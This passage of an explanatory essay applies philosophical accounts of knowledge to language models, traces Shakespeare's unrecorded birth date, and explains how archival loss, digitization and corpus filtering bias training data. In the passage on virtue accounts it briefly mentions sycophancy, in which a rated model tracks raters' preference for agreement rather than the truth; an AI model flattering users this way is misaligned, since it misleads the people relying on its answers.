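# What language models know: training texts, archival bias and the reliability of model assertions

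## What it would mean for a language model to know something

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous quantity of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When asked for the capital of Germany, the boiling point of ethanol or the birthday of William Shakespeare, a chatbot answers within seconds, usually correctly. The model's information comes almost entirely from texts that somebody wrote and other people preserved and digitized, rather than from visiting Berlin or heating ethanol. Whether such a system can know anything is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, as much as for computer science.

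A model's training corpus is the text its developers gather for it, including web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and forum posts. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that followed in the text, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token slightly more probable. This is called next-token prediction, and a model with no other training is called a base model. Given "The capital of Germany is", a good base model puts most of its probability on "Berlin". To write a longer passage, the model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again.

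A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Developers therefore add post-training, in which the model learns from sample answers, human ratings of its outputs, or tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that must pass a test. The weights normally stay fixed after that.

A trained model can answer a question using its weights and its prompt, the text it is given. Researchers call what it can state from the weights alone its parametric knowledge, whether or not a philosopher would call it knowledge. The prompt may contain only the user's question, or it may also include a document or pages fetched by a search system. Fetching these pages is called retrieval. The answer "Berlin" looks the same whether it comes from the weights or a retrieved page, but editing the page changes only the answer copied from it. For this reason Reynolds (2026),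 in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, assesses what he calls an arrangement, meaning a model together with whatever prompt, records, tools and human checkers are used for the task. Anyone who asks whether "it" knows something has to specify whether "it" is the model or the arrangement.

### Accounts of knowledge and what they ask of a model

Most accounts of knowledge start from belief, an awkward term for a machine. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that models have beliefs or intentions but still treats their outputs as knowledge claims, because they function that way for readers. A system with no access to delivery data that outputs "Your package arrives Tuesday" has made an unjustified assertion, whatever goes on inside it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives belief a working definition: a model believes a proposition if it assigns it high confidence relative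 to the alternatives, as when it rates "Berlin" well above "Hamburg" or "Munich" as the capital of Germany. The paper then translates five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions that a model could pass or fail.

The usual starting point is justified true belief, the view that a person knows that p if p is true, the person believes p, and the person has good grounds for the belief. Requiring good grounds rules out lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if tails comes up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), the "traditional" status of this analysis is a bit of a convenient fiction, since it was mainly spelled out by its twentieth-century critics. The most important of them was Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 described people whose beliefs were true and well grounded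 but right only by accident. Bertrand Russell had published a simpler case decades earlier, in which someone looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to show the right time. That person has a true belief and a decent reason for it, but does not know what time it is.

For a model, Fierro and colleagues treat justification as partial interpretability. A true belief counts as knowledge if someone can trace it to training data that unambiguously states it, or if the model can support it with sound reasoning. The tracing criterion is weak because a text can state something unambiguously without evidence, and the model's belief is then no better founded than the text. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) identifies a counterpart to Gettier's problem in AI agents, programs in which a model calls tools and acts on the results. According to the paper, common agent frameworks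 erase the boundary between what the system observed and what the model generated, so a generated sentence can be treated as knowledge even though nothing connects it to the facts.

Crispin Sartwell argued in 1992 that true belief is enough for knowledge, provided one is strict about what a belief is. A guess stands alone, whereas a belief belongs to a system of beliefs. In the formal version by Fierro and colleagues, a model holds p in this strict sense when

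1. it believes p;
2. it believes every proposition that follows from p;
3. it believes nothing from which the falsity of p follows.

If p is also true, the model knows p. This standard is unworkable if taken literally, for people as well as machines, because every proposition has endlessly many consequences and a tester can only sample them.

The team tested the idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model affirmed the proposition and correctly said that platypuses have fur. But it also said that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. It therefore failed the third condition and did not know the proposition. When the team asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model went through the features of a mammal and argued correctly that platypuses qualify, which was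 enough for justified true belief.

The model also met the predictive-success standard, which comes from J. L. Austin's view that knowledge is belief that proves successful over time. Fierro and colleagues read this as a relaxed form of coherent true belief, which requires only that the model probably be right about the consequences relevant to the matter at hand. "Mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals, so the lapse does little damage. It also seems minor because many people who know what a platypus is would agree in passing that mammals do not lay eggs.

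Common practice in computer science is laxer than any of this. In a widely used protocol from 2019, researchers take facts from a database, blank out a word and credit the model with knowing the fact if it fills the blank correctly. Some philosophers accept a lightweight sense of "know" that fits such a test. A teacher uses the word in this sense when counting right answers to find out how many pupils know the capital of Austria. But a model may fill in Berlin in one sentence about the German capital and Hamburg in a reworded one. Researchers who edit facts in a model's weights have moved closer to Austin's standard. After changing which club a model says the footballer Lionel Messi plays for, some of them also check its answers about his league and the country he lives in.

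On virtue accounts, knowledge depends on how the believer arrived at the truth. Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. One gust of wind may blow a skilful shot off course and a second may blow it back to the target, so that it hits, but not because of the archer's skill. For Sosa, knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Fierro and colleagues use Linda Zagzebski's version, which stresses motive, so they require that whatever causes the model to believe p be "motivated only by truthfulness". They admit that how to test this is an open question, but suggest examining whether a model's internal states separate reliable training text from unreliable text, or recall from guessing. Post-training adds another difficulty, because a model that learns from human ratings learns what raters approve of. Reynolds points to sycophancy, in which a system tracks its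 raters' preference for agreement very accurately but gets the subject wrong.

Timothy Williamson thinks it is a mistake to analyse knowledge into components. On his view, knowledge is more basic than belief or justification and should explain them. Fierro and colleagues translate this into the condition that p be in the model's "knowledge bank", without requiring p to be true. They note that on an extreme reading a model would know whatever it outputs, and they advise against using the condition. But the fault is in their formulation, because Williamson holds that knowledge is a factive mental state, one that can be held only towards truths. His view would first require a model to have mental states.

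The remaining account is tracking, which Robert Nozick defended in 1981. Its central condition, sensitivity, is that if p were false, the person would not believe p. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) also credits him with discussing adherence, the condition that if circumstances were slightly different and p were still true, the person would still believe p. Fierro and colleagues name Nozick as the source of justified true belief and describe Gettier as his challenger, although Gettier wrote eighteen years before Nozick's book, so tracking is missing from their five definitions. The omission is unfortunate because tracking suits a text-trained system unusually well. One can investigate whether belief depends on truth without first deciding whether a model has reasons or motives.

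Most epistemologists today reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the main argument, from Keith DeRose. George knows that he has hands. But if he were the handless victim of a demon that made him believe he had hands, he would still believe that he wasn't, so by the sensitivity condition he cannot know that he isn't. It seems absurd that he could know he has hands without knowing this. Sosa proposed replacing sensitivity with safety, which requires that p be true in all nearby situations in which the person believes p. We don't need to consider deceiving demons when we ask about dates, capitals and boiling points, so tracking remains a good diagnostic tool for these facts, even for someone who would not accept it as a definition of knowledge.

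### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed volunteers recruited through mailing lists and university contacts. Of the 105 responses, 50.4% came from philosophers, 36.2% from computer scientists, and the rest from people who were both or neither. Respondents read about an imagined discovery that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet* and rated five statements, one for each definition of knowledge, from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). Here a rating of 1 or 2 counts as disagreement and 4 or 5 as agreement.

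| Account | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 33.9% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as primitive | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Predictive success | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The survey did not discuss the logical consequences that a believer in p must also accept, so some philosophers may have been rejecting bare true belief. The word "useful" in the item on predictive success may also have misled people. Still, both groups preferred justification and virtue, which a fill-in-the-blank test does not measure.

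Among the philosophers, 11% said that language models have knowledge now and 54% said they do not. Computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. When asked whether models could have knowledge in theory, 24% of the philosophers said yes and 33% no, compared with 55% and 21% of the computer scientists. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, so a general prejudice against machines or animals does not explain the philosophers' doubts. These percentages represent few people (11% of the philosophers is about six), and the respondents were judging models from 2024 or earlier.

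### Tracking in two links

Someone who looks out of the window and believes that it is raining depends on one connection, from the rain to the belief. A model that has learned only from text depends on two, because the fact must leave a mark on the texts and the texts must leave a mark on the model. Nozick's condition then divides into two questions:

- **The record link.** If the fact had been otherwise, would the texts have been different?
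- **The model link.** If the texts had been different, would the model's assertion have been different?

A model can fail to track a fact even if a different fact would have changed the texts and different texts would have changed the model's answer, because statements about what would have happened do not always chain together. Suppose a single line in a village ledger is the only text that would have changed if a certain field had belonged to someone else. The model's answer would have to change with that one line, and it does not help that the answer would have changed if ten thousand web pages had. Let T be the change in the texts that would have followed if the fact had been otherwise. Tracking holds if (a) without the fact, T would have occurred, and (b) without the fact and with T, the model would not have made the assertion.

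The model link breaks when the record is good but the model's output does not depend on it. Reynolds imagines the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". It could come from a calibrated laboratory test, or from a text-only model that produces it because such a figure fits that kind of document. If the laboratory had found 4.1 mg, the model might well still have written 3.2. A better model or retrieval of the laboratory's report might fix this.

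Nothing similar repairs the record link between events and texts. Reynolds observes that dense propaganda, shaped by its effect on an audience or by party discipline, can leave statistical traces in a model as persistent as those of a scientific literature built on measurement. If the texts would have read the same whatever had happened, a model trained on them would also have been the same, apart from chance in the training. The record link therefore limits what any system can know from text alone. This limit is somewhat less strict than it looks, because it depends on the whole corpus, and a fact that no document states may still have left traces in several.

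Both questions need a date and a method. Reynolds separates derivative answerability, which a model inherits from corrections that people made to the texts before training, from live answerability, which needs a current route by which a new discrepancy can reach the output. A model whose weights were fixed in June cannot track the result of a July election from its weights, but it may with retrieval. Nozick's more careful formulation, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*, similarly makes sensitivity relative to the method by which the person came to the belief. For a model, recall from the weights and reading from a retrieved page are different methods, so the same sentence can track the truth when produced by one but not the other.

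### Shakespeare's birthday

Suppose a model outputs the sentence "Shakespeare was born on 23 April 1564." No record of the birth exists. The Shakespeare Birthplace Trust's *When Was Shakespeare Born?* explains that the surviving record is of his baptism on 26 April 1564, in the parish register of Holy Trinity Church in Stratford-upon-Avon. Bearman's *Parish register entry recording William Shakespeare's baptism* locates the entry on folio 5 recto of the baptismal register. The entry is itself a copy, and the *List of Non-literary References to William Shakespeare of Stratford-upon-Avon* treats all the register's entries from before 1600 as documents of 1600 for that reason.

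In *An Argument on the Assumed Birthday of Shakspere* (1864), the critic Bolton Corney searched back through two centuries of print for the source of the date 23 April. The earliest printed statement he found was a footnote of 1773, "Born April 23, 1564", in an edition of the plays by Samuel Johnson and George Steevens. The footnote accompanied an extract from the register made by Joseph Greene, a Stratford schoolmaster. Edmond Malone, the leading Shakespeare editor of the time, repeated the date as a fact in 1778. In notes published in 1821, after his death, he retreated to "probably" and conceded that there was no direct evidence. By then the date was widely repeated, and Corney listed more than thirty publications that gave it.

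Corney inferred that Greene took the date from the antiquary William Oldys, but admitted that he had no evidence for this. Shakespeare's monument gives 23 April as the day he died, and Oldys, in notes from before 1761, had misread it as the day of birth.

Later biographers, and the Trust's page, give the better-sounding reason that three days was a reasonable interval between birth and baptism. The Shakespeare biographer Lena Cowen Orlin, in *When was Shakespeare's birthday?*, traces this supposed custom to an 1848 remark about the astrologer John Dee, two of whose four children were baptised after three days. Corney's own examples range from one day to nearly four weeks. The rule that baptisms belonged on Sundays and holy days doesn't help establish the birthday either. Of 48 baptisms in Stratford in 1564, Orlin counts nine on Sundays and five on other holy days, and 26 April was neither.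 She concludes that we can know only that Shakespeare was born on or before 26 April.

The model's sentence fails the two-link test because the record link is broken. If Shakespeare had been born on 21 April, the register would very likely contain the same line, the monument would carry the same date of death, and whatever gave rise to the 1773 footnote would probably still have done so. The model link is probably sound, and the model tracks the tradition, since so many pages repeat the date that a model would have learned a different date if they had given one. The sentence also fails the safety test, because Shakespeare could very easily have been born on the 22nd or the 24th, and the output would have been the same.

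A model can also write "Shakespeare's baptism took place on 26 April 1564." If the ceremony had been a day later, the clerk would have written 27 April, and so would everyone since, unless someone made a mistake when recopying the register. Both links therefore hold, and a model may be in a position to know the date of the baptism but not the date of the birth, although it produces the two sentences with equal fluency.

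On the accounts that require truth but not tracking, whether the model knows the date depends on whether 23 April is right, which nobody can establish. If it is right, coherent true belief is an easy standard to meet. The model has to accept the consequences, for example that Shakespeare was born on a Sunday and died on his fifty-second birthday, and it must believe nothing that excludes the date. The lack of a surviving birth record does not exclude it. A belief taken from a tradition that was right by luck would therefore count as knowledge, which is a good reason to require more than coherence.

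Under justified true belief, whether a model knows Shakespeare's birth date depends on what one accepts as grounds. The protocol of Fierro and colleagues requires training data that unambiguously states the date, and such data is plentiful. Corney would not have been persuaded, since he wrote that even "ten thousand repetitions of an unwarranted assertion" could not make it more credible. But suppose that standard reference works are reasonable grounds, that Corney was right about Oldys, and that Shakespeare happened to be born on the 23rd. The belief is then true and well grounded, but it is correct only because an antiquary misread a monument, as in the stopped clock example.

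A virtue theorist would compare the model's answer to the archer's shot that hits the target only because of a second gust of wind. Repeating the most common date shows no competence at finding the true one, even if the two are the same. An output that gave the baptism as recorded and 23 April as a tradition would be a better candidate for knowledge, at least if it came from some sensitivity to the difference between a register and a footnote. The "knowledge bank" version of Williamson's view counts the sentence as knowledge whether it is true or false, simply because the model contains it. Williamson himself holds that knowledge must be safe, and this belief is not.

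In practice, predictive success is the easiest of the accounts to satisfy. The model's birth date can be used to answer quiz questions and work out the right age at death, and it matches the day on which people celebrate. But a historian could not use it to learn how soon Elizabethan families baptised their children, because it yields an interval of three days, which biographers had assumed in order to defend the date.

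Retrieval improves the answer but does not complete it. A model that fetches Orlin's article can report the baptism and label the birthday a tradition, and both statements track the facts. It still cannot supply the day of birth, because no surviving text is known to depend on when the birth happened.

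## How events become a training corpus, and what is lost at each step

The date of Shakespeare's baptism reached language models because people recorded it, kept the register and eventually printed the entry. Most events don't get that far. People have to write the event down, keep the document, catalogue it, scan it and turn the scan into machine-readable text. The builder of a training corpus then needs the legal right to use the text, and the text has to pass the builder's filters.

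Historians were studying such losses long before language models existed. The Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot, in *Silencing the Past* (1995), identified four moments at which silences enter history:

1. fact creation, when people make sources;
2. fact assembly, when people make archives;
3. fact retrieval, when someone draws on the archives to make a narrative;
4. retrospective significance, when a society settles which narratives count as its history.

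A training corpus inherits silences from all four, because it mixes transcribed sources with works of history and web pages that repeat what people have agreed to remember. Its builder also assembles a new archive with its own omissions.

Trouillot thought different silences need different remedies. He wrote about a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution and whom later historians forgot. The evidence was in known sources, so he could recover the story by rearranging it. The neglect of the revolution as a whole was harder to undo. In his view, the revolution was unthinkable even as it happened, so the sources already treated it as insignificant, and collecting more of them would not help.

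### Writing, keeping and cataloguing

Nobody can directly measure how much goes unwritten, but existing records show that officials wrote down what they needed for their work. The University of Illinois Library's *Havana customs house account book for 1825* describes a ledger in which a clerk listed enslaved people among other imports, in batches of 300, 450 or 700. The British government wanted to stop illegal trading after it abolished the transatlantic slave trade in 1807, so its colonial registers give names, ages, physical descriptions and family ties, according to the Guardian report excerpted in Repeating Islands' *Nearly 4m records of enslaved people in 20 former British colonies* (2026). Even these fuller registers reflect what officials wanted to know, which is why Trouillot wrote that "the production of traces is always also the creation of silences".

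A written document still has to last. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) gives a good estimate of how much medieval heroic and chivalric fiction, such as the romances about King Arthur, survived in six European languages. Scribes made every copy by hand, often on parchment, and a work was lost when its last known copy was gone. Later owners cut up parchment to strengthen book spines, to pack meat and, in one case, to stiffen a bishop's mitre.

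The method comes from ecology. Scientific American's *How Much Medieval Literature Has Been Lost?* traces the idea to a conversation in which Karsdorp compared lost literature to the living things that a wildlife survey misses. If a survey finds many species only once, it has probably missed a good many others. If it finds almost every species several times, it is probably close to complete. Kestemont and colleagues treated each work as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. Let f₁ be the number of works that survive in exactly one manuscript and f₂ the number that survive in exactly two. The estimate is then

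number of lost works ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂).

To see where this comes from, suppose that every work left λ surviving copies on average and that the actual number varied only by chance. The expected share of works with no surviving copy is e^(−λ), the share with one is λe^(−λ), and the share with two is (λ²/2)e^(−λ). Squaring the share with one copy and dividing by twice the share with two gives exactly the share with none. In reality some works were much more popular than others, so the formula underestimates the losses and its result is a minimum.

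Across the six languages, 326 works survive in one manuscript and 143 in two, which implies at least 372 lost works. Adding the 799 known works gives a total of about 1,170, of which 68.3% survive. An extension of the method gives an estimate of about 40,600 original manuscripts, of which 3,648, or 9%, are still known. That survival rate agrees fairly well with earlier studies that looked for the books listed in medieval library catalogues from the Holy Roman Empire and found about 7% of ordinary manuscripts and 20% of expensive ones.

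| Language | Known works | Estimated share of works surviving | Estimated share of manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 38.6% | 4.9% |
| Dutch | 75 | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| French | 222 | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| German | 128 | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Irish | 188 | 81.0% | 19.2% |

A model trained on every surviving English romance would therefore cover at most about four in ten of those that once existed. Survival rates differ between languages partly because of how scribes distributed their copying. French literature was large, but many of its works circulated in very few copies, so losing a few manuscripts could wipe out a work. In Icelandic and Irish, scribes spread copies more evenly across works. The more often people copied a work, the more likely it was to survive. The method cannot recover what the lost works contained, and it leaves out stories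 that people only told aloud.

Some documents survive, but nobody knows what is in them. The Austrian Academy of Sciences, which is developing language models for ancient Greek, estimates that one million Greek papyri have never been read. The project's leader said "hundreds of thousands" in a talk, *A multimodal LLM for Ancient Greek* (Dolganov, 2026), so the million is best treated as a rough estimate. According to the Academy's *Decoding Antiquity*, there is currently no way to get even an approximate sense of what the unpublished papyri contain. More recent archives have similar gaps. The Endangered Archives Programme's *Creating a digital archive of ecclesiastical records* reports that the Archdiocese of Santiago in Cuba holds more than a hundred volumes that historians have not examined. The British Library programme also found that Cuban churches hold records from parishes that war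 or natural disaster had destroyed.

Even a rich university library has an incomplete catalogue. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2025) describes how Harvard Library's share of the Google Books project was turned into a public dataset for training models. Of the 1,075,899 volumes on Google's list, only 43% had any information about their subject, and 32% had no usable date, partly because the date field for a periodical tends to cover its whole run. Anyone who wants to train a model only on texts from before a certain year has to date these volumes some other way or leave them out.

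### Scanning and transcription

Libraries do not scan a random sample of their books. Riddell and Bassett (2020) tested this in *What Library Digitization Leaves Out*, using exhaustive bibliographies of the novels first published in the British Isles in 1836 and 1838. They searched for each novel in the Internet Archive, HathiTrust, Google Books and the British Library. Novels by men and novels in several volumes were distinctly more likely than others to have digital copies. Riddell and Bassett expect similar patterns in neighbouring decades and in non-fiction, which is plausible, though their lists cover only novels from two years.

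For handwritten records, the delay can be very long. The British registers of enslaved people cover 1813 to 1840 and fill about 300,000 pages. Their nearly four million records became searchable online only in September 2026, when the genealogy company Ancestry digitized and indexed them, according to Repeating Islands. A corpus builder would still have to obtain the text before it could be included in a training corpus.

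Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the scanned image of a page into text, and it works much better on printed prose than on anything laid out in columns. Google's OCR quality scores for the Harvard volumes average 88 out of 100, and Cargnelutti and colleagues found the words generally satisfactory, but tables, graphs and sheet music often came out as jumbled fragments. A book of statistics can therefore count as digitized even though its numbers are useless to a model, because they are no longer linked to the rows and columns that gave them meaning.

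Handwriting used to be a much greater obstacle. *Recovering Hidden Histories*, a project on colonial Paraguay, estimates that one trained researcher would need 15 to 20 years of full-time work to transcribe its thousands of manuscripts about enslaved Indigenous people and people of African descent. AI is quickly reducing this work. The University of Southampton's *AI reads centuries-old handwriting to reveal Britain’s vast historic shipping trade* (2026) describes how historians scanned about 100,000 pages of port books, which officials kept from 1565 onwards, and taught software to read the officials' handwriting and changing spelling. Craig Lambert, who led the project, said the output still needed manual checking but the software had sped up the work enormously.

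Machine transcription also loses information. The historian Jesús Sanjurjo and his colleagues in Glasgow and Havana use an AI model to read the logbooks of Havana's royal prison, which run to twelve volumes and tens of thousands of pages. The Endangered Archives Programme's *Havana’s Royal Prison Logbooks (1836-98)* explains that they record thousands of men, women and children, both free and enslaved. The logbooks are written in corrosive ink on acidic paper and kept in a building without climate control. The model reads the handwriting quickly and mostly accurately, but Sanjurjo (2026) reports in *The Machine’s Silences* that its characteristic error is to leave things out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence, or the brief line recording that a prisoner died.

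Such an omission is much harder to notice than an invented detail. A reader can catch an invented detail by looking for it on the page, but a transcription without the line about a death still reads as a complete entry. The omissions Sanjurjo lists would also bias any statistics drawn from the text. If the model often skips deaths and second offences, the prison will seem less deadly than it was and its prisoners less likely to return. He gives no error rate and notes that these models' biases on Hispanic colonial records remain largely unmeasured.

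His team therefore has the model read each page twice, independently. The team records a confidence level for each field and keeps what the model read separate from what someone inferred. Comparing the two readings can also help estimate how much both missed. Suppose the first finds 90 marginal notes and the second finds 80, with 72 in common. The second reading caught 80% of the first one's notes, so its own 80 notes are probably about 80% of the total. That makes about 100 notes, of which the two readings together found 98. The estimate will be too low if both readings overlook the same faint notes.

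Text invented during transcription is a more serious problem in a corpus too large for anyone to check. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports that the builders of talkie, a model trained on 260 billion tokens of historical English text, used conventional OCR because newer AI transcription can insert present-day facts.

### Copyright and filters

Copyright removed very little of the Harvard collection. Cargnelutti and colleagues released 983,004 of the million or so volumes as public domain, and only 1.6% had a known copyright. Most of the other unreleased volumes had no scanned text. But copyright greatly affects which years a freely usable corpus can cover. Many American works from 1930 entered the public domain on 1 January 2026, as Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model* explains, and the boundary moves forward by a year every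 January. Of the Harvard volumes with a usable date, 89% are from 1820 to 1920. A developer who relies on such books gets a lot of Victorian prose and almost nothing from the past ninety years. Companies that train on copyrighted books avoid this gap, but several of them face lawsuits.

Some builders of web corpora leave out sites whose owners object. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes an open multilingual corpus whose builders checked each site's robots.txt, a small file that lists what automated visitors may fetch. They dropped sites whose file barred Common Crawl's crawler and sites that had no such file, so the corpus also lost sites whose owners had never thought about crawlers.

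Communities sometimes deliberately keep their texts out of training corpora. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin et al., 2026) cites the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, whose licence preserves Māori control over its language model and training data. Such an absence may limit what a model covers, but the community does not need anyone to fill the gap.

Most developers take much of their text from the web, and most of their corpora overlap with Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes Common Crawl's monthly snapshots as partial samples of the sites that a crawler can reach from a list of starting addresses, which volunteers first supplied in 2008. A page never enters the sample if none of the pages the crawler visits link to it.

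Builders then run the crawled text through a series of filters. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a typical recent sequence, used for a small German-first model. The model's developers block addresses on a list of sites with pornography, advertising, malware or fake news, then apply rules of thumb from older corpora and remove duplicates. To save computing time, they start with the filters that discard the most text.

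The rules of thumb for filtering pages can be crude. For a Tibetan model, developers collected 45 Tibetan-language websites by hand, then applied rules from other teams' pipelines for the general web. *From Curated Data to Scalable Models* (2025) reports that they removed every page containing a curly brace, which is usually a sign of computer code. They also removed pages with Wikipedia-style citation markers, so a page could be excluded because its author had cited sources. Losing good pages this way matters less in English than in Tibetan, where there may be no other page on the subject.

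Other filters try to judge quality. In one common design, developers train a small program to tell Wikipedia and other approved sources from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that look most like the approved ones. The program measures how closely a page resembles those sources, not whether it is true. *Data Caricatures* (2025) includes this design among the 16 filters it examines. Filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages that Reddit users had linked to tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. That review also finds that the usual pipeline removes minority dialects and languages with little online text, partly because software often fails to recognize them.

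The amount lost depends heavily on the filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) counted how many mentions of named entities, such as people and places, filters removed from a sample of training text. A list of forbidden words removed 1% to 4.2% of these mentions, while filters that compare whole documents removed 11.2% to 44.6%. Quality filters also left in a high percentage of the sentences the study classed as harmful, although some builders expect them to remove toxic text as a side effect.

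Language filters can be even more drastic. English makes up 43.8% of the tokens in the Harvard books, German 17.3% and French 14%. In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) point out that the common practice of keeping only English would discard half the collection. They also object to tools that remove title pages, footnotes and publishers' notices, which tell readers where a text came from. Their version labels these parts, along with languages and duplicate paragraphs, and lets users decide what to drop.

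### Selection weights

The combined effect of all these steps is a selection weight, the probability that a fact or view of a given kind passes from the world into the training corpus. For a kind x,

corpus frequency of x ∝ frequency of x in the world × selection weight of x.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all kinds gives each kind's share of the corpus. The selection weight is the product of the success rates at each step, where each rate counts only the material that got through the earlier steps. If people copy a text many times, the average number of copies replaces the probability, so a doubtful birthday can take up more of the corpus than a well-documented baptism.

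The losses at each step compound, as an invented example shows. Two groups each experience 100,000 events worth recording. Group A writes down 40% of its events and group B writes down 5%. Of these records, 20% survive for A and 10% for B. Libraries then make usable digital text from 50% of A's surviving records and 20% of B's, which leaves 4,000 records for A and 100 for B.

| | Group A | Group B |
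|---|---|---|
| Events | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Written down | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Surviving | 8,000 | 500 |
| Usable digital text | 4,000 | 100 |
| Selection weight | 4% | 0.1% |
| Share of the corpus | 97.6% | 2.4% |

Groups A and B had the same number of events, but A has forty times as many texts in the corpus. A's events were 8 times as likely to be written down, its documents were twice as likely to survive, and its surviving documents were 2.5 times as likely to be digitized. These factors multiply to 40. If libraries digitized every surviving document from both groups, B's share would rise only to 5.9%. Repeating each of B's texts forty times would make the shares equal, but the corpus would still describe only 100 of B's events, probably those of its more literate or prosperous members.

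Selection weights also differ between kinds of fact about the same people. Sanjurjo writes about Candelario Villafaña, a free Black tobacco grower from Santiago de Cuba whom a court sentenced in 1836 to two hundred lashes and ten years in a North African enclave. Most surviving records of lives like his are state ledgers. Someone who learned about free Black Cubans only from them would read far more about their alleged crimes than about their work growing tobacco.

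In real archives, the biases often favor the same groups. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth report in *History LLMs* that Ahmad, a speaker at a workshop in Zurich, argued that historical language models inherit unequal survival, unequal digitization and the dominance of certain languages. The formula explains why a group at a moderate disadvantage at each stage can almost vanish by the end.

### What the corpus cannot reveal about itself

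Someone who has only the finished corpus from the invented case can count 4,000 texts about group A and 100 about group B. The same counts would result if both groups had the same selection weight and A had forty times as many events, or if A had ten times as many events and four times the weight. The ratio in the corpus is the product of two unknown ratios, one of events and one of selection weights, and counting texts cannot separate them. A larger corpus from the same sources would only give a more precise estimate of the product.

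Kestemont and colleagues estimated the medieval losses from surviving manuscripts alone, which may look like an exception, but they had to assume that copies of a work resemble repeated sightings of a species. They also needed to know how many copies of each work survive, and a corpus builder who removes duplicates destroys that information. Even with the counts, the method estimates only how many works once existed in writing, not how many stories were never written down.

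Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the corpus to tell whether a pattern in it reflects the world or the way texts were selected. Filtering is the easiest step to study, because a builder can keep the text that went in and compare it with what came out. For digitization, researchers can use an independent list of everything that existed, such as the bibliographies that Riddell and Bassett used. For survival, they can use medieval library catalogues, although few exist and their compilers often left out cheaper books.

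What people never wrote down is the hardest to find out. Trouillot lists buildings, dead bodies and censuses among the concrete traces that limit what anyone can claim about the past. A census can show that a town had thousands of inhabitants even if only one family's letters survive, but it can't tell us what the missing letters said. A rate measured for one town or one kind of book may also be wrong for another.

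Klein and colleagues argue that archival silences can never be "de-biased" or modelled away, and that AI researchers should give up looking for a representative dataset. They are right about events that nobody recorded, but too pessimistic about the novels of 1836, since a library with a complete list can find the unscanned ones and scan them. They recommend marking the gaps that can't be filled, and cite the historian Jessica Marie Johnson, who borrows the idea of a null value from databases, an entry showing that something belongs in a field but that nobody knows what. Ordinary training text has no such entries. In the invented case, 99,900 of group B's 100,000 events contribute no tokens, and next-token prediction adjusts a model's weights only in response to tokens that are in the training text.

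## How training turns texts into stored facts

The rule for adjusting the weights fits on one line. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, write the quantity that training reduces, called the loss, as

L(θ) = −Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁; θ).

Here θ is the model's weights, tᵢ is a token in a document, and P is the probability the model gave that token given the tokens before it. The sum runs over every token in every document. With base-2 logarithms, a token adds 1 bit to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 6.6 bits if the model gave it 1%.

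Take a context that occurs many times in the corpus, such as "The capital of Germany is", and let p(y) be the share of occurrences in which token y comes next. If the model gives y the probability q(y), its average loss in that context is the cross-entropy

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

The first sum on the right depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. (Since ln z ≤ z − 1, the sum of p ln(q/p) is at most the sum of q − p, which is at most zero.) The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus.

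The formula has no term for truth. As Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) remark in *The Reversal Curse*, models learn to predict "what humans would write and not what is true". Truth can affect the result only through p, which reflects both what happened and the selection weights that decided which texts reached the corpus. This influence is strong for some facts, such as the boiling point of ethanol, which chemists measure at about 78 °C and record in writing.

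No real model reaches the minimum. Most sequences of more than a few words occur only once in a corpus, so a model has to use a limited number of weights to generalize from similar sequences. Which facts it stores depends on how often the texts state them, in how many wordings, and in which direction.

### Rare facts

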